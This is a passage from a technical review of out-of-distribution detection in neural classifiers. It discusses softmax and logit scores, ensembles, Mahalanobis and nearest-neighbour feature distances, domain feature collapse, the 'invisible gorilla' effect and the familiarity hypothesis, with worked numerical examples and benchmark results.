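### Familiar photographs that look uncertain

Confidence scores fail on ordinary photographs as well as on extreme cases such as far-off noise. Li and colleagues argue that these scores measure uncertainty about which known class an input belongs to (label uncertainty). A detector needs to measure uncertainty about whether the input comes from the training distribution (OOD uncertainty).

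A photograph of a desk might show a keyboard, a mouse and a monitor, all of which are ImageNet classes. ImageNet gives each photograph only one label, so it makes sense for a good classifier to divide its probability among several classes. If two classes have a logit of 9 and a third has a logit of 0, the maximum softmax probability is about 50%, and the baseline detector, which uses that probability, may flag the desk as novel. The maximum logit is still 9, so a detector that uses it could in principle avoid this error.

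Li and colleagues tested this with existing human annotations that list every valid label for an ImageNet photograph. They used five classifiers, from a small ResNet-18 to a very large model pretrained on internet images. Photographs with several valid labels had much higher average uncertainty than other ImageNet photographs on every score they used. When they compared the multi-label photographs with ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs from classes outside ImageNet's 1,000, the scores separated the two groups with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

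This result matters because the photographs with several labels come from the same source as the training data. They are neither blurred nor rare, and the classifier has learned to recognize the objects in them. A detector that flags them is detecting that an image fits several categories, which is nearly the opposite of fitting none.

### Unfamiliar images that look certain

The reverse error occurs when a new input looks much more like one known class than the others. Li and colleagues trained a small network to separate cars from trucks, then tested it on images of dogs. It labelled many of them as trucks, and its confidence scores for dogs overlapped completely with those for real trucks. The network had learned which features make an image more like a truck than a car, and some of the dog images evidently had those features.

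The same thing happens with larger classifiers. The Textures dataset contains photographs of patterns, including a class called "striped". ImageNet has no class for stripes, but Li and colleagues found that logit-based scores separated striped images from ImageNet photographs no better than chance. One possible reason is that ImageNet includes striped things, such as zebras. The researchers chose this class to illustrate the failure, so the result doesn't show how common such failures are.

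Their comparison of 14 ImageNet classifiers is more informative. It covered ImageNet-OOD, Textures and photographs of living species from the iNaturalist collection. Average FPR@95, the share of unfamiliar images accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of familiar ones, exceeded 60%, and the average for the maximum softmax probability was 66.5%. Random guessing would accept 95% of unfamiliar images at this threshold. The scores therefore beat chance but miss most unfamiliar images.

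Using the maximum logit instead of the maximum softmax probability helped on some datasets but not others. For a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, it lowered FPR@95 from 66% to 54% on Textures but raised it from 77% to 80% on ImageNet-OOD. A much larger model, ViT-G/14 DINOv2, did better on ImageNet-OOD but still accepted 56% of the images with the maximum softmax probability and 45% with the maximum logit.

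In a separate comparison of 54 models, better classifiers were generally better detectors. This somewhat supports Kuhn's idea that a more precise account of the familiar makes anomalies easier to notice. But among the most accurate models, results on ImageNet-OOD varied widely with the pretraining data. Some of the best had been pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which the ImageNet-OOD photographs come, so they had probably seen the supposedly new classes.

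Li and colleagues conclude that using a classifier's uncertainty to detect OOD inputs is a fundamental mistake. Their examples show that a classifier can be confident about a novel input or uncertain about a familiar one, and no threshold can fix that. But uncertainty and novelty often occur together, as the AUROC of 0.95 on scenes suggests. The score can be useful where they do, although engineers can't tell from familiar data alone whether they will.

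### A test on pairs of sentences

Li and colleagues ran a similar test on BART, a language model trained on the Multi-NLI dataset. Each item is a pair of sentences, and the model classifies the first as implying the second, contradicting it or doing neither. Its accuracy on familiar data was 96.3%.

The researchers then used two other datasets as unfamiliar inputs. SNLI contains pairs based on image captions, and QNLI contains pairs adapted from questions about Wikipedia articles. On SNLI, all four scores had an FPR@95 between 95.0% and 95.7%, which is no better than guessing. On QNLI, the paper's text reports an FPR@95 above 92%, but its detailed results range from 83% to 88%.

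The SNLI result is less damaging than it seems because SNLI uses the same three labels as Multi-NLI. The new pairs are a covariate shift and the model's categories still fit them, so a detector meant to find only new classes should accept them. QNLI is a fairer test because its task, judging whether a passage answers a question, doesn't quite match any of the three categories. Even by the lower figures, the scores missed more than four-fifths of the QNLI pairs.

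### Why ensembles and Bayesian methods don't remove the problem

Some researchers hope to fix confidence scores by separating two sources of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the data, as with the photograph of a desk. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing which model is right, and it is the only one of the two that more training data reduces. An unfamiliar input should have high epistemic uncertainty because the training data contain little like it.

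Bayesian methods estimate epistemic uncertainty by considering many plausible settings of a network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Each setting makes its own prediction. A deep ensemble is a cheaper approximation that trains several networks separately, often five, and averages their probabilities. The entropy of the averaged prediction then splits into two parts:

total entropy = average entropy of each prediction + disagreement.

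Suppose two networks each give a photograph 50% cat and 50% dog. The total entropy is 0.69, all from ambiguity and none from disagreement. Now suppose one network labels an aeroplane 100% cat and the other 100% dog. The average is still 50% each, so the total entropy is still 0.69, but all of it now comes from disagreement. A detector that uses only disagreement would flag the aeroplane and accept the ambiguous photograph.

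However, the networks may agree about the aeroplane even though it is new to them. Li and colleagues consider a Bayesian model with unlimited familiar data. The range of plausible parameters would shrink to a single setting, so disagreement would vanish for every input, including aeroplanes. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about which parameters are right, so it can disappear even when an input fits no learned category.

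One experiment used features from a trained ResNet-18 and fitted a Bayesian final layer to classify aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. As training data was added, the range of plausible parameters narrowed and out-of-distribution detection got worse, approaching that of a non-Bayesian network.

This experiment involved only the last layer, and the argument is less conclusive for a whole network. Many parameter settings might give the same predictions for every cat and dog but different predictions for an aeroplane. The predictions of separately trained networks could then still differ on aeroplanes, however many cats and dogs the networks were trained on. But training doesn't require them to differ, and the networks may learn the same shortcuts.

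Ensembles improve detection somewhat. Mukhoti and colleagues trained five networks on CIFAR-10 and measured the entropy of their average prediction. The AUROC for detecting house numbers was 0.977, compared with 0.944 for a single network, and for CIFAR-100 images it was 0.921, compared with 0.894. Using only the disagreement between networks, which separates out ambiguity, gave slightly lower figures on both. The separation may bring little benefit here because these datasets contain few ambiguous images.

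Ulmer and Cinà (2020), in *Know Your Limits*, extended the ReLU argument to such methods. They considered inputs such as medical records and let a single value grow without limit. They proved that, under mild conditions, a ReLU classifier's uncertainty settles at a fixed level instead of continuing to rise. This holds for maximum softmax probability and entropy, and also for ensembles and a common family of approximate Bayesian methods, including when they measure only disagreement. The fixed level might be high if the networks happen to disagree, but it doesn't reflect how far the record is from the training data.

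### Scoring ambiguity and novelty separately

Ambiguity and novelty can also be measured separately. Mukhoti and colleagues use softmax entropy only for ambiguity and measure novelty from the features. After training, they fit a Gaussian, a bell-shaped distribution, to the features of each class. An input counts as novel if its features have low density, meaning they lie where the fitted distributions predict few training examples.

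The test used *Dirty-MNIST*, a dataset of handwritten digits that includes ambiguous shapes, such as ones that could be more than one digit. Photographs of clothing served as the unfamiliar inputs. Softmax entropy separated clear digits from ambiguous ones, but its values for clothing ranged from low to high. Feature density separated clothing from both kinds of digit, but did not separate clear digits from ambiguous ones. A measure of novelty should treat the two kinds of digit alike, since both are familiar.

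Density worked this well only with a suitable network. In two older designs, the features of clothing overlapped with those of digits, a problem that researchers call feature collapse. Mukhoti and colleagues try to prevent it with a training constraint, which encourages the distance between two images' features to stay roughly in proportion to the distance between the images:

K_L × image distance ≤ feature distance ≤ K_U × image distance.

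K_L and K_U are positive constants. The lower limit matters most for detecting novelty, because it would stop two different images from having identical features. But a network that compresses thousands of pixel values into a few hundred features cannot satisfy this limit for every possible pair. The limit also gives no extra weight to the differences that separate a new class from an old one.

For networks trained on CIFAR-10, feature density raised the AUROC for detecting house numbers from the single network's 0.944 to 0.979, slightly above the ensemble's. For CIFAR-100 photographs, which look much more like the training images, the AUROC rose only from 0.894 to 0.913. Separate scores work well on ambiguous digits but improve detection much less when new classes resemble the old ones.

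Peng, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-dimensional Semantic Surprise Framework Based on Low-Entropy Semantic Manifolds*, divide the problem further by scoring novelty, ambiguity and conformity separately. They represent each class by several typical points among the features. Novelty is the distance from an input to the nearest of these points, d₁. Ambiguity is d₁ / d₂, where d₂ is the distance to the nearest point of any other class. An input at distances 1 and 1.1 has an ambiguity of 0.91 and a novelty of 1, while one at distances 10 and 11 has the same ambiguity but ten times the novelty. Conformity measures how far the input is from the average of all the training data.

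Another classifier then combines the three scores to sort inputs into familiar, near-OOD and far-OOD. Training it requires examples of all three groups, including unfamiliar inputs that engineers may not have in advance.

Combining scores doesn't reliably help either. Li and colleagues added a feature distance to the maximum softmax probability, which improved detection on Textures for some models but gave no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. Both kinds of score can miss a new input whose features overlap with those of a known class.

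## Feature distances tested on dogs shown to a classifier of cats, aeroplanes and trucks

A classifier's final layer reduces hundreds of features to one logit per class, which discards much of the information in the features. Some detectors therefore measure how far an input's features lie from those of the training data instead of using the logits. An aeroplane that a classifier confidently labels "dog" could still have features far from those of any real dog.

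### Two ways to measure distance

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a point is from an average, relative to how much the data normally vary. Kimin Lee and colleagues applied it to neural networks in 2018. Their method computes the average features of each class, μ_c, and a covariance matrix, Σ, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together. An input with features h gets the score

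M(x) = min over classes c of (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c).

If the features vary independently, this means dividing the difference along each feature by that feature's standard deviation, squaring the results and adding them up. The score is the total for the closest class.

Suppose a network has only two features, with standard deviations of 3 and 0.5. The average cat is at (0, 0) and the average truck is at (12, 0). Input A, at (3, 0), scores (3/3)² = 1. Input B, at (0, 2), scores (2/0.5)² = 16. B is closer to the average cat in a straight line, but it counts as much stranger because cats hardly vary along the second feature.

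The nearest-neighbour score, which Yiyou Sun and colleagues proposed in 2022, doesn't use averages. It is the distance from the input's features to those of the k-th closest training example, h_(k):

D_k(x) = ‖h − h_(k)‖.

Suppose the training cats are at (−3, 0), (0, 0.5), (0, −0.5) and (4, 0), and the trucks are much farther away. If k is 1, A scores 1 and B scores 1.5, so B is more unusual. If k is 2, A scores 3.0 and B scores 2.5, so A is more unusual. The engineers' choice of k can therefore change which input a detector flags.

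The Mahalanobis score needs class labels to compute the average features of each class. The nearest-neighbour score pools all the training examples and ignores their labels, but the features it compares usually come from a network that learned them by sorting images into categories. The score is therefore usually not a clear counterexample to the strong claim that recognising novelty requires categories.

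### Why the dogs went unnoticed

Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on three CIFAR-10 classes: aeroplanes, cats and trucks. It classified 95% of test images correctly. When they then showed it dogs, the Mahalanobis score separated the dogs from the three familiar classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

In a two-dimensional plot of the features, the dogs almost entirely overlapped with the cats. Cats were the only animals in the training data, so features that separate animals from vehicles were presumably enough to identify cats. Training did not require the network to learn how cats differ from dogs.

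This is the closest real case so far to the fox and dog with identical features, although it doesn't prove that the network's features contained no difference between dogs and cats. A two-dimensional plot can hide differences in other directions, and another score might have found them. The result does show that having a category for cats is not enough to distinguish dogs from cats. The choice of categories may have caused the problem, since a network trained to separate cats from foxes would have needed finer features.

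### How much of the error comes from the features

A detector can fail because the features don't contain the relevant difference, or because its score uses them poorly. To separate these causes, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle", a linear classifier, on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, then tested it on other images from the same two sources. A real detector can't be built this way because nobody has the unfamiliar images in advance.

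They treat the oracle's remaining error, 1 − AUROC, as unavoidable for any detector using those features. They then measure how much the Mahalanobis score improves when it uses only the most useful feature directions. With invented figures, if the ordinary score had an AUROC of 0.75, the improved one 0.86 and the oracle 0.93, the ordinary score's error of 0.25 would divide into 0.07 from indistinguishable features, 0.11 from irrelevant directions and 0.07 from other causes.

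The oracle only estimates the best possible performance. It is linear, so it can miss differences that a curved boundary would catch. It can also make the features look better than they are. Suppose dogs had exactly the same features as cats, and the familiar images were split equally among cats, aeroplanes and trucks. A detector that gave every animal the same high score would rank dogs above all the vehicles and tie them with the cats. Its AUROC would be 2/3 + 1/6, or about 0.83, but it could never flag a dog without also flagging the cats.

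### Irrelevant directions

Li and colleagues tested four ImageNet classifiers, two ResNets and two vision transformers (ViTs). They combined the features of familiar and unfamiliar images and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most. They kept the top 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever gave the Mahalanobis score its highest AUROC. This raised AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the ViTs, it closed nearly all of the gap between the Mahalanobis score and the oracle.

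Irrelevant directions can sharply lower AUROC because each one adds random variation to the score. Suppose an unfamiliar input is four standard deviations from the familiar average along one direction and typical in every other. If the features follow bell curves, a score using only that direction has an AUROC of about 0.995. With 512 independent directions, familiar scores have a standard deviation of 32, while the unusual direction raises the unfamiliar input's score by only 4² = 16 on average. AUROC falls to about 0.64, even though the features still contain the difference.

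Keeping only the useful directions is difficult because they depend on what is unfamiliar. For one of the ViTs, directions chosen using the new classes in ImageNet-OOD improved detection of those classes but made detection much worse on Textures and iNaturalist. Two existing methods try to reduce the influence of irrelevant directions using only familiar data. One of them, Relative Mahalanobis, subtracts the input's distance to the average of all the training data. On ImageNet-OOD, both methods helped the ResNets but gave the ViTs little or no benefit.

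Modelling the familiar features more accurately doesn't solve this problem either. Li and colleagues gradually replaced the measured covariance of a ResNet-50's features with the identity matrix, which treats all directions as equally variable. As they did so, the model fitted familiar images less well, but its AUROC on ImageNet-OOD rose steadily. This is evidence against applying Kuhn's idea too directly to detectors, since the model that described familiar images more precisely was worse at detecting novel ones.

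### Larger models

Larger models trained on more varied images tend to learn more features, so they should represent more of the differences between classes. Li and colleagues compared twelve models and found that this improvement was slow when the new classes resembled the old ones. Even for the largest model, ViT-G/14 DINOv2, the oracle's error on ImageNet-OOD was more than 5%.

The best practical detector for each model also did consistently worse than the oracle. Choosing directions with knowledge of the unfamiliar images closed much of this gap, so irrelevant directions are a problem for large models too. DINOv2 probably represents many differences that a small classifier would lose, but a detector still has to weight them correctly without knowing which ones will matter.

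### When every training image is of the same kind

In the dog example, the new class resembles one the classifier learned. *Domain Feature Collapse* argues that a classifier can also fail to represent much more obvious differences if all its training images come from one domain, such as X-rays or satellite photographs. If every training image is an X-ray, knowing that an image is an X-ray doesn't help the classifier distinguish diseases.

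The paper proves this for an idealised form of training. It divides an image x into class features, x_y, and domain features, x_d, which are statistically independent of each other. The network turns x into a representation z, from which it predicts the label y. Training minimises

L = I(x; z) − β I(z; y),

where I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reveals about another, and β is a positive constant. The first term penalises the network for keeping information about the image, and the second rewards it for keeping information about the label.

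Suppose the class features carry 2 bits of information, all useful for predicting the label, and the domain features carry 3 bits. A representation that keeps both has a loss of 5 − 2β. Dropping the domain features lowers the loss to 2 − 2β, because they don't help predict the label when every training image has the same domain. By the theorem, the best representation contains no information about the domain features (I(x_d; z) = 0).

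Ordinary training doesn't minimise exactly this loss, and the researchers accept that real networks may not discard everything. They ran experiments on eleven datasets, including playing cards, butterflies, rocks and slides of colon tissue. For each dataset, they held out a third of the classes and trained on the rest, then tested detectors on the held-out classes and on images from other domains, such as handwritten digits and house numbers. They repeated this with five random choices of classes.

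The table gives the average AUROC for a ResNet-50, excluding the rock dataset, which the paper treats as an outlier. The last two rows use DINOv2, which learned its features from a large set of images without class labels.

| Detector | Held-out classes | Other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.783 | 0.874 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.784 | 0.944 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.761 | 0.911 |
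| Nearest neighbours on DINOv2 features | 0.651 | 0.996 |
| DINOv2 filter, then nearest neighbours | 0.758 | 0.992 |

The failures on other domains are surprising because a handwritten digit looks nothing like colon tissue. For the colon classifier, the maximum softmax probability had an average FPR@95 of 53%. In the paper, a false positive is a familiar image flagged as foreign, so this appears to mean that a threshold strict enough to catch 95% of the foreign images would also flag about half of the colon slides. (The abstract gives 53% as the figure for handwritten digits, but the detailed results give 38%.) The rate was 96% for textures and only 3% for chest X-rays, so how different an image looks to a person is a poor guide to how well the detector will do.

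However, these results don't show that the domain information had disappeared. On the same colon classifier, the nearest-neighbour score had an FPR@95 of 13%, compared with 53% for softmax. Detection this good proves that the features contained a difference, either because they kept some information about the domain or because the foreign images also had unusual class features. Poor detection may only mean that the score uses the features badly, and the paper acknowledges that it never measured zero information directly.

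### Looking again with different features

The paper proposes checking each image twice. A filter first measures the distance from the image's DINOv2 features to their 50th nearest neighbour among the training images, with a threshold that accepts 99% of the training data. If the image passes, a second detector checks it using the classifier's own features. The filter made detection of other domains almost perfect and hardly changed the results on held-out classes (see table).

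Changing the features changed which inputs the detector missed, as the weak claim predicts. The filter still depends on which images count as familiar. The rock dataset contained outliers, such as a marble countertop, which pushed the threshold so high that FPR@95 on other domains was 52.5%. Setting the threshold to accept 98% of the training data instead of 99% cut this to 27.9%.

In the DINOv2 rows, which also bear on the strong claim, nearest neighbours detected other domains almost perfectly without using class labels, either to learn the features or to compute the score. That is good evidence that a detector can flag obvious novelty without being taught categories, although DINOv2 may have formed groups of its own. On held-out classes, the same detector scored only 0.651, against 0.761 with the classifier's features. Training on labelled classes seems to help when new classes closely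 resemble old ones, though the classifier had also been trained on images from that domain. The label blindness theorem, discussed later, explains one way that features learned without labels can fail.

### Black ink on a skin photograph

A new object can also appear in an image that otherwise looks familiar. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied which of these objects detectors miss. The title refers to a psychology experiment in which people counted basketball passes between players in white shirts. Many failed to notice someone in a black gorilla suit walking through the scene. Later experiments found that people are more likely to notice an unexpected object if it resembles what they are watching.

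One classifier learned to tell malignant skin lesions from benign ones using photographs without ink marks, rulers or colour charts. The researchers then tested detectors on photographs containing ink or charts, whose colours they had labelled by hand. The Mahalanobis score's AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink than for black, even though red ink looks more like a lesion and might be expected to be harder to detect.

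The photographs with red marks might have differed in some other way, so the researchers also recoloured the charts. They turned red, orange and yellow charts black, and gave charts of other colours the average colour of a lesion. For most methods, the lesion-coloured versions were still easier to detect.

An experiment with chest X-rays tested the cause more directly. The classifier had to recognise enlarged hearts, which appear as bright areas. The researchers added small squares to the test images, and bright squares were easier to detect than dark ones. They then trained new classifiers on X-rays with the hearts artificially darkened, and dark squares became easier to detect. How easily a square could be detected therefore depended on which features the classifier had learned to use.

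Anthony and colleagues compared 40 detection methods on seven benchmarks. On real skin photographs, methods based on features from the network's inner layers had an AUROC that was on average 7.1 percentage points lower for objects coloured unlike the lesions than for lesion-coloured ones. The drop was 1.5 points for methods based on the network's last layer or output. This smaller drop doesn't make the second group better overall, because the methods that were best at finding lesion-coloured objects tended to lose the most. In a test on metal nuts, the AUROC of the nearest-neighbour score dropped from 0.71 to 0.37, worse than guessing, but the test had only 16 unfamiliar images.

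Ink doesn't change whether a lesion is malignant, so the skin tests involve covariate shift, and the model's categories still fit. Missed detections still matter because the classifier's accuracy fell by about 20 percentage points on photographs with purple ink and 9 on photographs with black ink.

The proposed explanation is that colour differences lie mostly along directions in which the familiar features already vary a lot. The Mahalanobis score divides by this variation, which is how a difference of 3 became a score of 1 for input A. The black ink may therefore be well represented in the features but add little to the score. This plausibly explains why detectors miss large colour differences, but it doesn't fully explain why lesion-coloured objects are easier to find.

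To test it, the researchers found the five directions that best separated similar from dissimilar colour charts, removed them from the features and then tried to detect ink. The gap between ink colours narrowed for several methods. Unlike the directions in Li and colleagues' experiment, these transferred from one kind of unfamiliar object to another, perhaps because both tests involved colour. But finding them required examples of unfamiliar objects. Randomly varying the colours during training doesn't require such examples, but it had inconsistent effects, and its strongest form reduced the classifier's accuracy by 5.5 percentage points.

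### What newer scores can recover

Researchers continue to find better ways to use the same features. Pasarkar and Dieng (2026), in *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measure how much an input would increase the diversity of each class. Their diversity measure roughly counts distinct items. Two images with identical features count as one, while two whose features point in unrelated directions count as two. An input that adds a lot of diversity to the classes it most resembles is probably new. The score also uses the classifier's probabilities, giving more weight to likelier classes.

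On ImageNet, the Vendi score had an average AUROC of 0.885 across three networks and five sets of unfamiliar images, compared with 0.868 for a refined Mahalanobis score and 0.791 for nearest neighbours. It worked about as well with 1% of the training data as with all of it. On the hardest set, SSB-Hard, it led the other methods but reached only 0.752. Pasarkar and Dieng chose the Vendi score's settings using images of random noise as stand-ins for unfamiliar inputs, and acknowledge that these may not resemble what a deployed model encounters.

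Wang and Xiao (2026) prove in *Attraction—Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection* that if a new score ties or reverses any two inputs that the old score ranked, it must do worse than the old score on some possible combination of familiar and unfamiliar data. Suppose the old score ranks input y as stranger than input x. If x were the only familiar input and y the only unfamiliar one, AUROC would fall from 1 to 0.5 if the new score tied them, or to 0 if it reversed them.

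That extreme case doesn't rule out improvements on realistic data, but Wang and Xiao also found the problem in practice. They tested a rule that moves an input's features towards the closest class before scoring it. After they tuned the rule on ImageNet, it raised AUROC there from 0.718 to 0.729 on held-out images. With the same settings, it lowered AUROC on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a 200-class version of ImageNet by 0.4 to 1.4 percentage points.

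A new score can detect a difference that an older score ignored or obscured with irrelevant feature directions. But if the features don't represent the difference, no score computed from them can detect it, even one that also uses class probabilities, as the Vendi score does.

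## Blurred objects and unknown names: detecting missing familiarity

A new object may activate features in a classifier that known objects don't, or it may fail to activate the features that known objects do. Dietterich and Guyer (2022), in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, argue that detectors based on the maximum logit detect new objects mainly by the absence of familiar features, and that new features contribute little.

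In the conference talk *AI in Open Worlds*, Dietterich (2024) gives the example of an elephant shown to a classifier that has no elephant class. A person would probably notice the trunk and tusks, but according to the familiarity hypothesis, the classifier's score drops only because the elephant's head doesn't activate features learned from other things.

This is plausible because a classifier computes a logit by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding up the results. Suppose the dog class gives a weight of 1.5 to a fur feature and 1 to an ear feature. A typical dog activates them at 4 and 3, so its logit is 9. An elephant might activate them at 0.5 and 1, for a logit of 1.75. If no other class has a high logit, the detector flags the elephant, even though no feature responded to its trunk.

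### New objects activate fewer features

Several groups had already found that new objects produce smaller feature values overall. Dietterich and Guyer trained a network on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and tested it on all ten. On average, photographs from the known classes had about ten features with a value above 1, while those from the new classes had about six.

In a plot of the features, the known classes formed separate clusters and most of the new objects lay in the middle. This is a problem for outlier detection, which assumes that unusual inputs lie far from the rest. Dietterich cites an experiment by Garrepalli in which a network learned 80 of the CIFAR-100 classes and the other 20 were new. Two outlier detection methods applied to the network's features had AUROCs of 0.51 and 0.44, no better than guessing. Scoring inputs by their maximum logit gave an AUROC of 0.72.

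### Blurring the object and keeping the background

Smaller feature values could come from an unfamiliar background as well as from an unfamiliar object. To separate the two causes, Dietterich and Guyer used PASCAL VOC, a collection of photographs that come with an outline of each object. They trained a classifier on eight classes, including dogs, birds and trains, and held out seven others, including cats, cars and sofas. They also made a copy of each photograph with the object heavily blurred and the background left sharp.

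If a feature's value differs between the two copies, the feature must depend at least partly on the object. If the value stays the same, the feature may respond to the background or to the object's outline, which the blurring left in place.

For each class, they averaged how much blurring changed each feature. They called a feature a presence feature if blurring lowered its value by more than 0.02, and an absence feature if blurring raised it by more than 0.02. A network can build an absence feature by subtracting another feature's value from a large constant, so the result is high when the other feature is low.

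A feature's weight for the class can be positive or negative, which gives four types. The last column of the table shows how much each type lowered the logit of one new object, image 838.

| Type | Blurring a known object | Weight | Effect of blurring on the logit | Logit lost in image 838 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive presence | lowers the feature | positive | falls | 6.232 |
| Negative absence | raises the feature | negative | falls | 1.114 |
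| Negative presence | lowers the feature | negative | rises | 0.130 |
| Positive absence | raises the feature | positive | rises | 0.050 |

Dietterich and Guyer calculated these figures for the class with the highest logit for image 838. For each feature, they took the amount it adds to that logit in an average photograph of the class and subtracted the amount it added in image 838. The four types of feature together account for a loss of about 7.5 in the logit. Positive presence features, such as fur for the dog class, make up 83% of the loss, and negative absence features make up another 15%.

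Image 838 is an extreme case, since it had the lowest maximum logit of the 857 images of new objects. But across the whole set, positive presence features still explained nearly all the variation in the score. In the images that the detector scored as least novel, these features were more active than in an average photograph of the known class. The detector misses such objects because they have many familiar features. Dietterich reports similar results for vision transformers.

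The breakdown is incomplete because it sorts features using only photographs of known objects. A wheel feature hardly changes when a photograph of a dog is blurred, so it belongs to none of the four types for the dog class. If the network's best guess for a car is "dog", active wheel features may have lowered the dog logit, but the table would not include their effect.

Another of Dietterich and Guyer's results suggests that this gap doesn't matter much. They tested DICE, which sets 90% of the final layer's weights to zero, including all the negative ones. It keeps only the weights that usually add most to the logits of known objects. A wheel feature could then no longer count against "dog", yet DICE detected new classes almost as well as the maximum logit did.

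### Three predictions

Dietterich and Guyer derived three predictions from the hypothesis. They expected the maximum logit to beat the Mahalanobis distance, because each logit uses the features that matter for its own class, while the Mahalanobis distance weights features the same way for every class. The table gives the AUROC for telling known classes from new ones.

| Dataset | Known / new classes | Maximum logit | Maximum softmax | DICE | Mahalanobis |
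|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 6 / 4 | 0.883 | 0.878 | 0.868 | 0.597 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10 / 10 | 0.757 | 0.726 | 0.738 | 0.540 |
| ImageNette | 6 / 4 | 0.814 | 0.784 | 0.771 | 0.454 |
| ImageNet, easy | 1,000 / 1,000 | 0.818 | 0.785 | 0.815 | 0.635 |
| ImageNet, hard | 1,000 / 1,000 | 0.732 | 0.718 | 0.733 | 0.515 |

Although the prediction held on every dataset, it doesn't hold for every network. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues, 2026) compared the same two scores on eight sets of unfamiliar images. With a ResNet-50, the maximum logit had the higher average AUROC, 0.872 against 0.740 for the Mahalanobis distance. With a vision transformer, the Mahalanobis distance had the higher average, 0.894 against 0.753.

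Irrelevant feature directions could also explain the weak Mahalanobis results. Li and colleagues showed that these directions can keep the score from detecting a real difference, which would happen whether or not the familiarity hypothesis is true. This prediction therefore provides the weakest evidence of the three.

Dietterich and Guyer used their blurred photographs to test the next prediction, that hiding part of a known object would make it look new. The AUROC for telling known objects from new ones was 0.671 when both were sharp, and 0.540 when the known objects were blurred. The result fits the hypothesis, since blurring removes familiar features without adding a new object. But blurred objects are also unlike anything in the training data, so a detector of new features might have flagged them too.

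Finally, they predicted that training on additional classes would help, because the network would learn more informative features. They picked ten CIFAR-100 classes as known and ten as new. They trained one network on only the ten known classes and another on these plus the 80 remaining classes. When they scored the test images, they ignored the logits of the 80 extra classes. Training on the extra classes raised AUROC from 0.757 to 0.886.

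The features also became more specialised. Without the extra classes, most features were active on 30–50% of the known photographs, and none were active on fewer than 20%. With the extra classes, many more features were active on only a few photographs. Specialised features detect novelty better because a new object is less likely to activate them by accident.

Detection improved with more categories, but the detector never used the extra categories when it scored an image. They helped by changing the features, so the result supports the strong claim, that recognising novelty requires categories, no more than it supports the weak one. The network with the extra categories also trained on about nine times as many photographs, and some of the improvement may have come from the additional data.

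After this training, new objects still activated fewer features than known ones. Dietterich and Guyer suspect this is unavoidable when the training data doesn't contain the new classes, and compare it to the kittens that ignored a rod held at an unfamiliar angle.

### A hoverboard next to a dog

A detector that relies on missing familiarity can miss an unknown object when a familiar one is also present. Suppose a photograph shows a dog next to a hoverboard, and the classifier has no class for hoverboards. The dog activates the fur and ear features as usual, so the dog logit is still about 9. The hoverboard may activate other features, but if their weights for "dog" are close to zero, they hardly change the logit, and the detector accepts the photograph.

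Dietterich gives the related example of an elephant with wings. A classifier trained to recognise elephants would still classify it as one, and the wings would not change the elephant logit.

Dietterich and Guyer suggest finding the objects in a photograph first and then scoring each one separately. This would work for the hoverboard if the object finder detected it, but a finder trained only on known objects might miss it. They therefore also propose training a detector of "interesting image content" of any kind. A region that looks interesting but activates few learned features could contain something new. Neither proposal obviously helps with the winged elephant, where the new part belongs to a familiar object.

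They also predict that an attacker could easily hide a new object by changing the image slightly, because the change would only need to raise the logit of one known class. Hein and colleagues had already done something similar with random noise, altering it until a classifier labeled it with almost full confidence.

In his talk, Dietterich concludes that detecting novelty requires distances or joint distributions, which describe how features occur together. Wings might be normal on a bird and a trunk normal on an elephant, but an animal with both would be improbable. A logit can't represent this well because it only adds up separate contributions.

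### Measuring what the network leaves unexplained

In *Don't Miss Out on Novelty*, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2023) tried to detect new features directly. They reasoned that if a network responds to only part of an image, the rest may contain something new.

Their method uses a B-cos network, which makes it possible to calculate which parts of an image the network responded to. A unit in an ordinary layer multiplies its inputs by its weights and adds up the results. A B-cos unit also reduces its output when the pattern of inputs doesn't match the pattern of weights:

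output = ‖w‖ ‖x‖ |cos θ|ᴮ × sign(cos θ).

Here x is the input, w is the list of weights, and θ is the angle between them. B was usually 1.5 in these experiments. If cos θ is 0.5, raising it to the power of 1.5 gives 0.35, so a poor match counts for less than it otherwise would.

For any given image, all the layers of a B-cos network combine into a single list of weights, with one weight for each number in the image. This list is called the explanation. Training encourages it to resemble the parts of the image that produced the output. Sivaprasad and Fritz define the novelty of an image as

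G(x) = 1 − cos(explanation, image).

Suppose an image has three patches with values (1, 0, 0), and the explanation is also (1, 0, 0). Their cosine similarity is 1, so the novelty is 0. If something new appears in the second patch, the image becomes (1, 1, 0). If the explanation stays the same, the cosine similarity falls to 0.71 and the novelty rises to 0.29. This score could therefore change when a hoverboard appears beside a dog, even if the logit for "dog" stays the same.

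The full method adds G(x) to a familiarity score, which is the distance from the image's features to those of the two nearest training images. Sivaprasad and Fritz tested the method on anomaly detection, treating one class at a time as normal. For each class, they trained a network to distinguish normal photographs from artificial images with similar overall statistics.

The improvements were mostly small. On pairs of similar classes, such as dogs and wolves, the new method's AUROC was 0.911, compared with 0.894 for the best earlier method based on familiarity. On photographs of manufactured objects with defects, it was 0.893, compared with 0.864. But PatchCore, a method that compares small patches of an image with patches from normal images, reached 0.991 on the same defects. On cars, the new method did slightly worse than the familiarity method (0.905 against 0.908).

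Sivaprasad and Fritz found that accuracy for dogs against wolves rose from 0.78 with their own familiarity score to 0.91 with the combined score, but accuracy for trucks against pick-up trucks stayed at 0.83. They also report about 40% fewer errors on three benchmarks. This result is harder to interpret because they describe the errors as missed anomalies in some places and as false alarms in others, and because they chose the thresholds using knowledge of the correct answers.

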